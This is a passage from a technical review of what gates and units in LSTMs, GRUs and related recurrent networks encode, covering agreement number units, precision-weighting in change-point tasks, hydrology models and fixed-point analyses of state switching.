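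If the subject is plural, the input gate of the singular unit, unit 988, should stay closed, and the plural unit stores the number instead. A researcher who watched only that gate would therefore miss the beginning of every plural subject.

Averaged over the test sentences, the measured gates of both units followed this scheme, except that the input gate was lower but not yet closed at the word just after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number (as in "boy scouts"). The cell values suggest that storage also departed from the scheme. The singular unit's cell fell below −1, which can't result from a single write into an empty cell, because the candidate is always above −1. Either the unit wrote to the cell over more than one step, or the forget gate had not fully cleared the cell.

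This is close to the common reading of gates. A fall in the forget gate and a rise in the input gate mark the start of the state, and a high forget gate with a low input gate marks its continuation. Lakretz and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, then applied it to later words. It kept working on the cells of the two number units, but on the rest of the network it failed completely around the second noun, where it gave the number of "cars" instead of "boy".

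The gate plots are more convincing because ablation identified the units before their gates were examined. With 1,300 units and three gates in each, a search through the gates would probably find a few that change at the subject by chance. The ablations removed whole units, so they show that the network uses what these units store, but they don't test the timing of the gates. One could test the timing directly by holding the singular unit's input gate half open throughout the sentence and checking whether "cars" then disrupts the verb's agreement.

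Other units also help determine the verb. Lakretz and colleagues found ten short-range units that encode the number of the latest noun, and removing them hurt performance on simple sentences more than removing random sets of the same size. Interference from these units may explain why the network sometimes chose the wrong verb even though the two long-range units almost always encoded the right number in those cases. For those sentences, the long-range units' cells would be a better guide to the subject's number than the network's prediction.

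### What drives the number units' gates

A gate that opens at subjects but not at other nouns needs some information about grammar. To find the source of that information, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure at each word from the activity of all the units. They chose the words so that depth did not depend only on position in the sentence. The model predicted depth well (R² = 0.85), and a few units had unusually large weights.

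In one of these, unit 1150, cell activity rose from the subject to the main verb and then dropped abruptly. This happened even when another verb came in between, as in a relative clause. The unit also had exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units hold their content. When its activity turns negative at the end, the push reverses and the number units can store new content.

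The network has a signal for "a subject is waiting for its verb", and the number units' gates respond to it. But the clearest record of that state is the *cell activity* of unit 1150. The state's beginning and end appear in the gates of units 776 and 988 because training happened to connect those units to unit 1150. Removing the whole group of syntax units significantly reduced accuracy on most of the sentences with an intervening noun, but this does not isolate the effect of unit 1150.

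The result also holds in other networks. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) extends the same approach to Italian, using one existing network and 19 new ones trained from different starting weights. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit had the same pattern. Its input gate opened at the subject and then stayed shut until the verb, while its forget gate stayed high. Seven of these networks used a single unit for both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative for the other. The networks also developed units for grammatical gender, which in Italian has to match between a noun and a later adjective.

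The Italian study also found a case that this mechanism cannot handle. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", a second subject, "farmer", appears before the verb that goes with "boy". The few number units are already storing the number of "boy", and the networks did worse than chance on the inner verb, "watches". An input gate that stays shut until the outer verb, "knows", would also not respond when the inner state begins, so even in the best case for reading gates, they can miss the start of a state.

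Research on agreement has since moved largely to transformers, which have no LSTM-style gates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks individual neurons in the transformer pythia-1b through training and finds that a sparse circuit accounts for most of its agreement behaviour. A network without such gates can therefore also concentrate this task in a few units.

### Two gates among 650

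The number units also show how much an average can hide. If two forget gates in a layer of 650 go from fully open to fully closed while the others stay still, the layer's average falls by

$$\frac{2}{650} \approx 0.003$$

The other gates also fluctuate. If they did so independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would fluctuate by about 0.008, more than twice the size of the signal. In the 32-unit speech networks, a single gate closing completely would have moved the average by 0.03, which is easier to see but still small.

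Foo and Chang (2026), in *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models*, tested averaging directly on simulated data. One of their processes was a two-state hidden Markov model with a 10% chance of switching state at each step. They trained 32-unit LSTMs and GRUs to predict the next observation, and compared the gates with the typical amount by which that observation should move the forecast, given everything seen so far. This amount, which is known exactly for the simulated data, is large when the current state is uncertain, so it tends to spike near state changes.

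In earlier work, Foo and Chang proposed that a forget gate approximates the ratio of this quantity to its previous value, but their new test refuted the idea. On the hidden Markov data, the LSTM's average forget gate had a rank correlation of only 0.02 to 0.03 with the ratio and 0.06 to 0.09 with the quantity itself (1 would mean identical ordering). The individual gates had a standard deviation of about 0.20, but their movements largely cancelled, so the standard deviation of the average was only 0.02.

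Looking at single units helped in only one case, the LSTM on the hidden Markov data, where the best unit had a correlation of 0.48 in absolute value. The best GRU unit on the same data reached only 0.06, and the best units on a second process with changing states reached 0.03 and 0.11. With tens of thousands of data points, all of these correlations were statistically significant, so significance alone could not distinguish the useful unit from the others.

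A linear probe that read all 32 gates together scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on held-out sequences. However, Foo and Chang had to train it on the true values, which nobody has for real data. It is also unclear how much of this result is specific to the gates. The network computes them from the previous hidden state, so all 32 together may carry nearly the same information as that state.

### Gates that learn which inputs matter

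How does a gate come to hold information across irrelevant words in the first place? Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, argue that the standard account leaves this out. Gates protect a network from the vanishing gradient once they have suitable values, but the network has to learn those values through the same gradient. For a single GRU unit with old value $h$ and candidate $\tilde h$, the learning signal for the update gate $z$ at a given step is

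$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \delta\,(h - \tilde h)$$

where $L$ is the error at the end of the sequence and $\delta$ is the part of the error signal that gets back to that step. If the gates have not yet learned to keep information, $\delta$ is tiny for early steps, so early gates receive almost no instruction.

To test this, Fan and colleagues built sequences that contain two informative symbols among many fillers. Both informative symbols come from the same set, either {0, 1} or {2, 3}, and the network has to report which set they came from and whether they are equal. The hard and easy sequences are equally long, but the informative symbols are at opposite ends of the hard ones and among the last ten symbols of the easy ones.

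GRUs and LSTMs trained only on hard sequences fell to about 50% accuracy as the sequences grew longer, which is the score for recognising the set and guessing the rest. When 20% of the training sequences were easy, both averaged around 90% or more on hard test sequences at every length tested. A recurrent network without gates stayed near 50% on long sequences with either kind of training. When only the set {2, 3} had easy examples, accuracy on {0, 1} still rose to roughly 70–85% on longer sequences, so part of the learned gating carried over.

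Karpathy and colleagues' guess about the quote cell fits this result, and so do the number units. Ordinary text contains many sentences like "the boy greets". A network could learn from them to store a subject's number before it has to retain that number while reading other nouns.

Fan and colleagues also plotted the gates during training on a simpler version of the task, with only the symbols 0 and 1 and sequences of length 100. In a successful GRU run, the average update gate rose for fillers and fell for informative symbols. The network had learned to keep its state across the fillers and update it when a 0 or 1 arrived. In a run with only hard sequences, the gates did not clearly separate the two kinds of symbol.

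The LSTM's forget gate also rose for fillers in a successful run. But Fan and colleagues warn that the gate's average does not show whether the state is preserved, because the change in a cell also depends on the input gate and the candidate. They therefore measured how far the hidden state moved at each step and found that it moved less at fillers than at informative symbols. The plots come from single runs, and without interventions on the gates it is unclear how much this pattern contributed to success.

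If trained gates generally write at informative inputs and keep their content otherwise, they would mark *relevance*, which is different from a change of state. In the simpler task, the answer depends on whether the two symbols differ. One can compute it with a running answer that starts at 0 and flips only at a 1. The GRU's gates fell for both symbols, although a 0 leaves this running answer unchanged.

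The same paper has stronger evidence from two simplified designs, minGRU and minLSTM, whose gates depend only on the current symbol. With easy examples in 40% of the training data, both solved the simpler task perfectly in all 25 runs at every length. Their gates have the same value for every 0, whether or not that 0 changes anything, so the gates only had to distinguish the symbols that matter from those that don't.

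The worn machine's vibration readings might likewise include an occasional inspection report. If recent readings have been ambiguous, a report of "healthy" is useful, and a good network should write it to memory even though the machine has not changed. A real change can also be irrelevant to the task. At "cars", the text moves from a singular noun to a plural one, but the singular unit's input gate stays shut because the grammatical number of "cars" doesn't affect the verb.

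### A state-tracking head in a newer network

*On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) shows that several recent recurrent models, including Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, can be written with input and forget gates much like an LSTM's. It also predicts that these models would track states considerably better if the forget gate could range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, studied a network with this wider range. It was a DeltaNet, the family of models that store values under keys and correct them with a write strength, $\beta$. At each step, the old memory is multiplied by

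$$I - \beta\,k k^\top$$

where $k$ is the current key, a vector of length 1, and $I$ leaves everything as it is. With $\beta = 0$ the old memory stays the same, and with $\beta = 1$ the network erases what it had stored under that key. With $\beta = 2$ it reverses the sign of that content instead. This is useful for shuffling things. For two stored items and the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$,

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

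which swaps them. (Since $\beta$ goes up to 2, it is a close relative of a gate, not a gate in the strict sense.)

Siems and colleagues trained the network on transcripts of Python sessions in which commands shuffle five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. The DeltaNet with the wider $\beta$ range learned to track the variables and continued to do so on longer transcripts. A transformer and a DeltaNet with $\beta$ limited to 1 did not reliably learn the task.

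Siems and colleagues then looked at $\beta$ in every head (a layer contains several heads, each with its own memory). Head 3 in layer 12 was the only one in the whole network that consistently set $\beta$ to about 2. They gradually scaled $\beta$ down towards the ordinary range in one head of that layer at a time, and accuracy fell only when they did this to head 3. Unlike the ablations of the number units, this intervention changed only the gating within the head, so it is good evidence that the network needs these particular values to track the state.

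But head 3 stands out because its $\beta$ is nearly always 2, so a plot of $\beta$ over a transcript would be mostly flat. Which items trade places depends on the key.

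## Where does a gated network hold information about a change?

In the agreement network, the activity of one unit was the clearest record of a subject whose verb had not yet appeared, and the gates of other units responded to that activity. The words show where that state begins and ends. Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, studied networks that have to infer changes that no single observation reveals. The joint activity of the units revealed much of what these networks had learned, but the study did not examine the gate values.

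### A probability that jumps

Each sequence had 380 observations, each 0 or 1. A hidden probability set how often a 1 appeared. At every step, this probability had a 1 in 75 chance of jumping to a new value between 0 and 1, so a typical sequence had about five change points. The network received one observation at a time and output the probability that the next one would be a 1. Its 3,200 training sequences had no labels marking the changes.

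This task avoids the main problem with the speech studies, which is that the sound itself usually changes at a boundary. If the hidden probability of a 1 jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the next observation is still a 0 or a 1, and a 1 is only four times as likely as before.

The main network was a GRU with 11 units. Foucault and Meyniel trained 20 copies of it, and 20 copies of each of three reduced versions:

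- One had no gates, so every unit replaced its old value at each step, as in an ordinary recurrent network.
- One had gates but no connections between units, so each gate received only the current observation and its own unit's previous value.
- One had gates and connections, but its recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values, and training adjusted only the output.

They compared all of these with an optimal agent, which knows how the sequences are generated and applies Bayes' rule. The full GRU scored 99% on a scale where the optimal agent scores 100% and a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0%. A simple average that discounts old observations at a fixed rate scored about 95%, so a high score is weak evidence that a network adapts to changes.

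The effective learning rate is more informative. Foucault and Meyniel ran the networks on 10,000 sequences with change points at the same steps and averaged the learning rate at each step. The optimal agent's rate peaked after a change point, and the GRU's peaked at the same time and almost as high. The reduced networks had lower and earlier peaks, and higher rates between changes. All weights were fixed during these tests, so the GRU adjusted its learning rate through its activity.

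### Reading the precision of an estimate

The learning rate should vary even if the hidden probability never changes. Suppose all values of that probability are equally likely at first. The best prediction for the next observation is then 0.75 after two 1s, and also 0.75 after 29 1s and nine 0s. If a 1 comes next, the first prediction should rise to 0.80 and the second to only 0.756. The prediction error is 0.25 in both cases, so the learning rates are 0.2 and 0.024.

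The difference comes from the precision of the two estimates. The standard deviation of the belief about the hidden probability is 0.19 after the short history and 0.07 after the long one. Foucault and Meyniel define precision as the negative logarithm of this standard deviation and call the adjustment of the learning rate *precision-weighting*. When a change seems likely, precision falls, so the next observations change the estimate more.

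They tested whether the networks contained this quantity by fitting a weighted sum of the 11 units' activities to the optimal agent's precision. On new sequences, the precision estimated from the GRU's units had a median correlation of 0.82 with the optimal value, although training had rewarded only good predictions. This estimate also correlated with the network's next learning rate at −0.79, compared with −0.88 for the optimal agent.

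Estimates near 0 or 1 tend to be more precise, so a readout of precision could do fairly well just by following the network's prediction. To check this, Foucault and Meyniel calculated the mutual information between the read precision and the prediction, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It was 5.2 in the network without gates, 0.7 in the full GRU and 0.6 in the optimal agent. The precision read from the ungated network was therefore largely its prediction in another form, while the GRU held the two separately.

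As in Bruckner and colleagues' model, low precision does not always mean that a change has happened. A readout of precision would also be low at the start of every sequence, when there are few observations.

### Changing the precision but not the prediction

These correlations don't show that the network uses the precision, so Foucault and Meyniel intervened on it. They added a small vector $q$ to the units' activities, chosen to satisfy

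$$q \cdot w_p = 0, \qquad q \cdot w_\psi = \delta$$

where $w_p$ contains the weights from the units to the output, $w_\psi$ contains the weights of the precision readout, and $\delta$ is the desired change in precision. The first condition keeps the current prediction the same, and with it the error on the next observation.

Suppose a network has three units, its prediction depends on the sum of units 1 and 2, and its precision readout is the sum of units 2 and 3. Subtracting 0.1 from unit 1 and adding 0.1 to unit 2 raises the precision by 0.1 without changing the prediction. With 11 units, many such vectors of changes exist. Foucault and Meyniel drew them at random and kept their total size constant, so that a larger change in precision did not also mean a larger overall change to the units.

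They did this at 1,000 time points, with five levels of $\delta$, and measured the learning rate at the next observation. In the full GRU, the learning rate changed in proportion to the change in precision, and in the direction precision-weighting predicts. The reduced networks did not show this effect. This is good evidence that the GRU uses the information the readout decoded.

### What part the gates play

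Two of the three reduced networks still had gates but failed, which shows that gates alone are not enough for precision-weighting at this size. The gates also need trained weights and information from other units.

Gates probably help because precision-weighting requires multiplication. The prediction should move by the learning rate times the error, and both vary from step to step. A GRU can multiply two varying quantities directly, because its state moves by $(1-z)(\tilde h - h)$. An ungated network has to approximate the product by combining many units.

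An ungated network can perform nearly as well as a gated one if it has enough units. When reviewers objected that the study could not show gating to be necessary, Foucault and Meyniel agreed and added an ungated network with 1,000 units, which reached 97.6% of optimal performance. They estimated that an ungated network would need more than 10,000 units to match the GRU, which had 11. They also trained an LSTM with 11 units, which performed as well as the GRU. However, because the LSTM has a separate cell state, they could not always repeat the same analyses and interventions on it.

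Like Wu and King's speech experiment, the comparison does not include a version with a constant, partly open gate. Removing the gates fixed the update gate at 0, so the units also lost their built-in ability to keep part of their old value.

The GRU computes its gates from its 11 activity values and the new observation, so a gate cannot contain any information about earlier observations that the activity lacks. Foucault and Meyniel told the reviewers that their gate variables are "merely for convenience of exposition". A gate could still make the activity's information about earlier observations easy to see. If an update gate gave the units roughly the same weights as the precision readout does, it would rise with precision and fall after a change point, as the common reading predicts.

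The published results do not show whether this happened, because neither the results nor the methods include any analysis of gate values. The intervention does not settle it either, because changing the activity also changes the next step's update gates, reset gates and candidates, any of which could alter the learning rate. Repeating the intervention while holding the update gates at the values they would have had without the intervention could test this. If the learning rate no longer changed, the effect would have to pass through those gates.

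### Evidence of a change that the network has not observed

In a harder version of the task, the chance of each observation depends on the one before it. One hidden probability governs whether a 0 follows a 0, another governs whether a 1 follows a 1, and the two jump independently. GRUs trained on these sequences reached 98% of optimal performance. The table gives the drop in performance, in percentage points, from removing each part of the network.

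| Removed from the GRU | One hidden probability | Two hidden probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| Connections between units | 2.9 | 18.5 |
| Training of the recurrent weights | 11.0 | 29.9 |

In the harder task, removing the connections between units hurt performance more than removing the gates. This task requires the network to maintain two estimates, though each prediction needs only one. Foucault and Meyniel could decode both estimates from the network's activity at the same time, and each had a correlation of 0.97 with the optimal estimate. For the precisions of the two estimates, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.76.

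They then trained new networks on sequences in which both probabilities always jumped together, so evidence that one had changed was also evidence about the other. To test whether the networks had learned this, they began with 74 observations in which a 1 followed a 1 with a probability of only 0.2. They recorded the network's prediction after a 0, presented a streak of 1s, and recorded the prediction after a 0 again. In half the tests, they swapped the roles of 0 and 1.

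A streak of ten 1s contains nine repetitions. If the probability of repetition were still 0.2, the chance of nine in a row would be about one in two million, so the streak is overwhelming evidence of a change. It contains no example of what follows a 0, but a network that has learned the coupling should still move its estimate for that case back towards 0.5.

Some revision is correct even without coupling, because the unobserved probability might have changed in the meantime. The chance of this is 13% over ten steps and 63% over 75 steps. Foucault and Meyniel therefore compared networks trained on coupled changes with networks trained on independent changes. The GRUs trained on coupled changes revised their estimate of the unobserved probability significantly more, over a wide range of streak lengths. None of the reduced networks showed a difference.

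This result is closer to evidence of an inferred *change* than the precision results are, since the network revised an estimate without receiving a new observation of that kind. The coupling made very little difference to overall accuracy, so the networks learned it from a weak training signal. But the experiment measured only predictions, so it doesn't show which units or gates carry the inference.

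### Networks trained on other patterns of change

Training on prediction alone can produce this behaviour because the best predictor of such sequences has to take possible changes into account. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, set out the argument. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that a network gives to a whole sequence $x$, and let $\xi(x)$ be its true probability, averaged over all possible change times and all possible values of the hidden probability between them. Then

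$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\log \frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right] \ge 0$$

with equality only if $\rho = \xi$. Minimizing prediction error therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian inference, provided that some setting of its weights can express the solution and that training finds it. Genewein and colleagues also prove that a model without memory cannot in general do this. Their proof requires a memory of some kind, but does not specify gates.

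Researchers trained LSTMs, ungated recurrent networks and transformers on sequences of 256 zeros and ones, using several rules for when changes happen. The best-trained networks of each type predicted almost optimally, except that the ungated recurrent network did slightly worse under one rule. Since transformers and ungated networks can also predict well, success on the task does not imply that an LSTM's gates detect changes.

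Under one rule, all segments had the same length. The networks reliably learned when to expect a change, and performed as well as a predictor given every change time. Under another rule, a sequence had a 50% chance of changing at its midpoint, each half had a 50% chance of changing at its own midpoint, and so on. A good predictor should assign a higher probability to a change at step 128 than at step 127. If a gate in such a network moved at step 128, it could be responding to the position in the sequence, even if no change had taken place.

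The training sequences also affected what the networks learned. When Genewein and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of up to 4,096 observations, all the designs did worse than at their training length, though LSTMs were among the best. The researchers studied predictions and did not look for change signals inside the networks.

### Snow and soil moisture in the cells

Hydrologists have examined LSTMs for a hidden state that changes more slowly. Snow that falls in December may not reach a river until May, so a network that predicts a river's flow from the weather has to retain information about the snow for months.

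In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained a separate LSTM with ten cells for each of two American river basins. Each network received 365 days of weather data and predicted the river's flow on the last day. The dataset had no snow measurements, so the researchers compared the cells with the snow and soil water that an established hydrological model calculated.

In the snowy basin, some cells were highly correlated with the modelled snow. The best-matching cell behaved as a store of snow should. It began to fill in October as temperatures fell, and emptied as they rose again. Precipitation raised its value and sunshine lowered it, but only when temperatures were around or below freezing.

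Kratzert and colleagues also estimated how many days of past weather affected each prediction. In summer, the number was below 10 to 20 days. It climbed through the winter to 140–150 days, stayed there while the snow melted, and then dropped sharply. The predictions therefore stopped depending on the winter's weather at about the time the snow ran out, as we would expect if the network discarded old information when the state changed. But the calculation doesn't examine the gates. The snow cell could empty because its forget gate falls, or because its candidate turns negative while the gates stay the same.

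NeuralHydrology's software tutorial *CustomLSTM* plots the gates for one year of data from one basin. They are noticeably active around days 25 and 220, when precipitation is heavy. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that the gates may respond to rainfall that is already visible in the input.

In traditional hydrological models, the flow out of a store usually depends mainly on how full that store is. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) points out that a gate in a standard LSTM, by contrast, can depend on the values of every other cell in the layer. A gate on the snow cell might therefore change because the soil is wet.

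The stored information can also be spread across several cells. In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) trained a single LSTM on 669 British river catchments and fitted linear probes to all 64 of its cells. The probes were fitted to match soil moisture and snow depth values in a widely used weather and land-surface dataset that the network had never received. The median correlations for soil moisture were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.89 in the upper three layers and 0.77 in the deepest. For snow depth, the median was 0.84 in the 33 catchments with significant snow.

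When Lees and colleagues paired the cells from one catchment with the soil moisture of another, the correlations fell only from 0.84–0.90 to 0.68–0.76, because much of Britain gets wet and dries out at the same times. Shifting the data by 180 days reduced them to 0.26–0.63. The cells therefore hold information about the particular place and time, but much of the correlation comes from weather that neighbouring catchments share. The median correlation was 0.64 when the target was a separate satellite-based estimate of soil moisture.

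Neither study altered the cells to see whether the predicted flow would change, so they support the claim that the information can be decoded but don't test whether the network uses it. Other evidence suggests that an LSTM's memory can behave quite unlike a physical store. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark of physical consistency, includes a flood-forecasting LSTM that failed every test with inputs outside its training range. As the simulated storms grew to ten times the largest on record, the predicted runoff rose by only 7% of the added rain. A catchment whose soil can hold 320 mm of water cannot absorb a storm of 526 mm, so much more of the rain should have reached the river.

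One remedy is to make the cells conserve water by design. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) describes such a network for a snowy watershed. Its cell values follow satellite-based soil moisture closely over time, on both daily and monthly scales, but differ from it on which parts of the watershed are wettest. Part of this difference may come from the satellite product, which relies more on its own land-surface model when the ground is frozen or snow-covered.

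## Can a network switch between discrete states without gates?

Foucault and Meyniel's ungated network predicted well once it had 1,000 units, but the hidden quantity in that task could take any value between 0 and 1. A machine that is either healthy or worn sets a different problem. A network that follows it should hold one of two states against noise, then leave it quickly. A single ungated unit can do this:

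$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

Without input, the unit settles at about +0.96 or −0.96, depending on the sign of its starting value. Suppose it is at −0.96 and receives an input for one step. An input of 1.5 moves it to −0.39, and it then falls back to −0.96. An input of 3 moves it to +0.80, and it then rises to +0.96.

Gates are therefore not necessary for switching between discrete states. It is less obvious how large trained networks switch, and whether networks with gates switch differently.

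### Fixed points and the paths between them

The unit's two resting values are fixed points. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a way to find such points in large trained networks. If $F(h)$ is the state that follows $h$ when there is no input, the method searches for states that minimize

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(h) - h|^2$$

(This version is for networks that update in steps; theirs ran in continuous time.) The function $q$ is zero at a fixed point and small at a *slow point*, where the network barely moves. The Jacobian at such a point describes how small disturbances develop nearby. Around a stable fixed point, or attractor, they fade in every direction. Around a saddle point, they grow in some directions, often just one or two, and fade in the others. In the one-unit network, zero is an unstable fixed point, and an input has to push the unit past zero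 to change its state.

Sussillo and Barak trained an ungated network of 1,000 units on the three-bit flip-flop task. Each of three inputs is usually zero but occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs must show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input, so the network needs $2^3 = 8$ memories. Searches from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points: eight attractors (one for each memory), 16 saddles with one unstable direction, and two points with four unstable directions and no obvious use.

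To test what the saddles do, they took a pulse that flips one bit and gradually raised its size from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the network's path came closer to the saddle between the two memories, until it crossed over and ended at the new memory.

A network can hold a memory without a true fixed point if its state sits at a slow point, where it drifts so slowly that it hardly moves during the task. When Sussillo and Barak trained another network to average the last two pulses it had received, it stored them on a two-dimensional sheet made up almost entirely of slow points.

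### The same layout with and without gates

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared ungated networks, GRUs, LSTMs and a simpler gated design. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the flip-flop. To compare the flip-flop networks, they mapped each one's fixed points and the routes between them by starting the network 100 times near each fixed point and recording where it went.

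All four designs had very similar maps, even though their patterns of activity differed. A representative network had eight attractors with saddles between them, as in the earlier study. The designs also used much the same strategy on a task that required a running total. However, the ungated networks held the total in a single slow mode, while the gated ones spread it over many.

The comparison only works for networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks with an unusual number (less than 10% of them). A 2026 survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, still describes the layout as conserved across networks trained on the same task. Other results suggest that whether it is conserved depends on the task and the training method.

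In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or checking the weather. In ungated networks, GRUs and LSTMs, the states at the end of each sentence formed seven clear clusters. But the ungated networks and GRUs had only three to five stable fixed points, and the number varied with the design and the layer sizes. A network doesn't need a separate stable fixed point for each type, probably because it only has to be in the right region when the sentence ends.

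Networks can also solve the flip-flop task without settling into a stable state for each memory. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, penalized ungated networks for resembling ordinary trained ones. These networks held the eight memories without stable fixed points, though their output was slightly imperfect. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started from an ordinary solution and gradually changed its weights in directions that barely affected the output. The eight attractors disappeared, but accuracy stayed above 99.9%. Between pulses, the network's state kept drifting within eight separate regions, mainly in directions that don't directly affect the output.

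### Networks that generate their own transitions

In the flip-flop task, an input pulse marks every change of state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, removed that cue by training ungated networks to imitate hidden Markov models with only random noise as input. These networks generate state changes themselves, so they are evidence about how recurrent weights can carry out a transition, but not about how a network infers one from observations.

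The networks followed the rule

$$h_t = \text{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is fresh noise at every step and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. At each step, the network gave a score to each of three symbols, and a random draw based on those scores chose the output. Most of the analysis concerns networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs.

The simplest target had two latent states, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state emitted symbol 1 in 99% of steps, and the other emitted symbol 3 in 99% of steps. Other targets were chains of three, four or five states, where each move led to a neighbouring state and the intermediate states emitted mixtures of the same two symbols.

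Since both the target and the network are random, no single output sequence is correct. The training loss therefore compares batches of sequences, pairing generated sequences with target sequences so that the total distance is as small as possible. If the targets are 111 and 333 and the network produces 333 and 111, the distance is zero. If it produces 111 twice, one copy must be paired with 333, so the loss is positive. Exact pairing is slow to compute and gives no gradient for training, so Torre and colleagues used the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version that can match one sequence partly to several others.

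The trained networks closely matched the targets in the distance between paired sequences, the frequency of each symbol, how often one symbol followed another, and how often the output changed.

Without noise, a network trained on two latent states always settled at a single fixed point, rather than having two attractors as one might expect. With noise, it moved around a closed loop in one direction, slowing in two regions where different symbols dominated. More variable noise made the loop larger. The noise averages zero, but it can still raise a unit's average output because ReLU turns negative inputs into 0. For example, a unit with a total input of −1 outputs 0. If noise adds +2 or −2 with equal probability, the unit outputs 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5.

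Torre and colleagues divided the loop into zones by *residency time*, the average number of steps before the highest-scoring symbol changes. They measured it by running the network repeatedly from the same point, with new noise each time. They also counted how often that symbol's score switched between rising and falling before the change.

| Zone | Residency time (steps) | Reversals in the leading score | Effect of small disturbances |
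|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | more than 8 | about 5–20 | fade in essentially all directions |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | about 2–4 | grow in a few directions |
| Transition | less than 2 | fewer than 1 | little effect on the path |

Runs that started from the same point in a cluster spread out when the noise differed, and only some of them left the cluster. Runs that started in a transition followed nearly the same path to the next cluster regardless of the noise. The noise therefore determines when the network leaves a state but has little effect on the transition once it has begun.

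### The units that start a transition

In the network trained on two states, two groups of three units start the transitions, one group for each direction. Torre and colleagues call them *kick neurons*. In the cluster the network is about to leave, their total input is strongly negative, so ReLU keeps them silent. In the kick-zone, their input rises close to zero, where a little noise can switch them on, and during the transition it is positive.

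Two larger populations accumulate the noise. Each excites itself and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and its kick neurons. When one population becomes active enough, its kick neurons push the network out of the cluster.

Torre and colleagues also tested this circuit with interventions, running the network for 60 steps with and without each change, from the same starting points and with the same noise. Silencing the kick neurons or removing the noise that reached them through the corresponding population trapped the network in its current cluster. Doubling either made the network overshoot the opposite cluster. Interventions on units outside these populations did not stop the switching.

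The activity of six units in this network marks a change of state. ReLU acts as a kind of on–off switch for these units, but it is not a gate in the LSTM sense because the network does not compute a separate value to multiply their signal.

### More latent states but no more slow regions

The networks trained on chains of three, four and five states kept the same kind of loop and did not develop additional slow regions. They changed the angle between the loop and the output weights, which produced less extreme mixtures of symbols.

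This is less surprising in view of how the chains work. The study kept the chance of going straight from one end to the other at 5%, so states in longer chains are much shorter-lived:

| States in the chain | Chance of moving to a given neighbour | Average stay in a state (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 20 |
| 3 | 22% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 37% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 47% | 1.3 |

By definition, a cluster has a residency time of more than eight steps, so it could hardly correspond to a state that lasts one or two. The definition also makes intermediate states hard to detect. The middle state of the three-state chain emits symbols 1 and 3 equally often, so a region that represented it would have no clear leading symbol. Its residency time would probably be short however long the network stayed there.

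The output also contains little evidence of the third state. A two-state model can give every single symbol, pair and triple the same probability as the three-state chain does. In this model, the state switches with a probability of about 11% per step, and each state emits its main symbol about 90% of the time, the opposite symbol about 9% and symbol 2 about 1%. The two models differ only in patterns of four or more symbols. Three of the study's four measures of success use only single symbols or neighbouring pairs, so they could not distinguish the models. The loss compares whole sequences and could in principle detect the difference.

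When Torre and colleagues trained a network on a model with three states that each favoured a different symbol, the network developed several loops joining pairs of slow regions. The number of slow regions therefore seems to depend on which differences between states matter for the output. All the target models had symmetric transitions and at most three symbols, so richer processes may lead to other arrangements. But a network can closely reproduce a process's statistics without a separate region for each latent state, so there may not be a distinct internal event for each change point.

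### Could a gated network do this with its gates still?

The toy LSTM that tracked the worn machine changed state with both gates fixed, but only because its readings kept pushing it. A gated network can also use its recurrent weights, which act through the candidate, to hold one of two states and switch between them with constant gates. Take a GRU with one unit and set all its gate weights and biases to zero, which fixes both gates at 0.5. If the recurrent weight in the candidate is 4, the reset gate halves it to 2, and the update becomes

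$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

This unit has the same two resting values as the ungated one. Can and colleagues showed that the update gate does not affect where a GRU's fixed points lie. If the unit starts at −0.96, an input of 3 lasting two steps moves it to −0.08 and then to +0.46, and the unit continues to +0.96 after the input ends. It switches from one resting value to the other while both gates stay constant.

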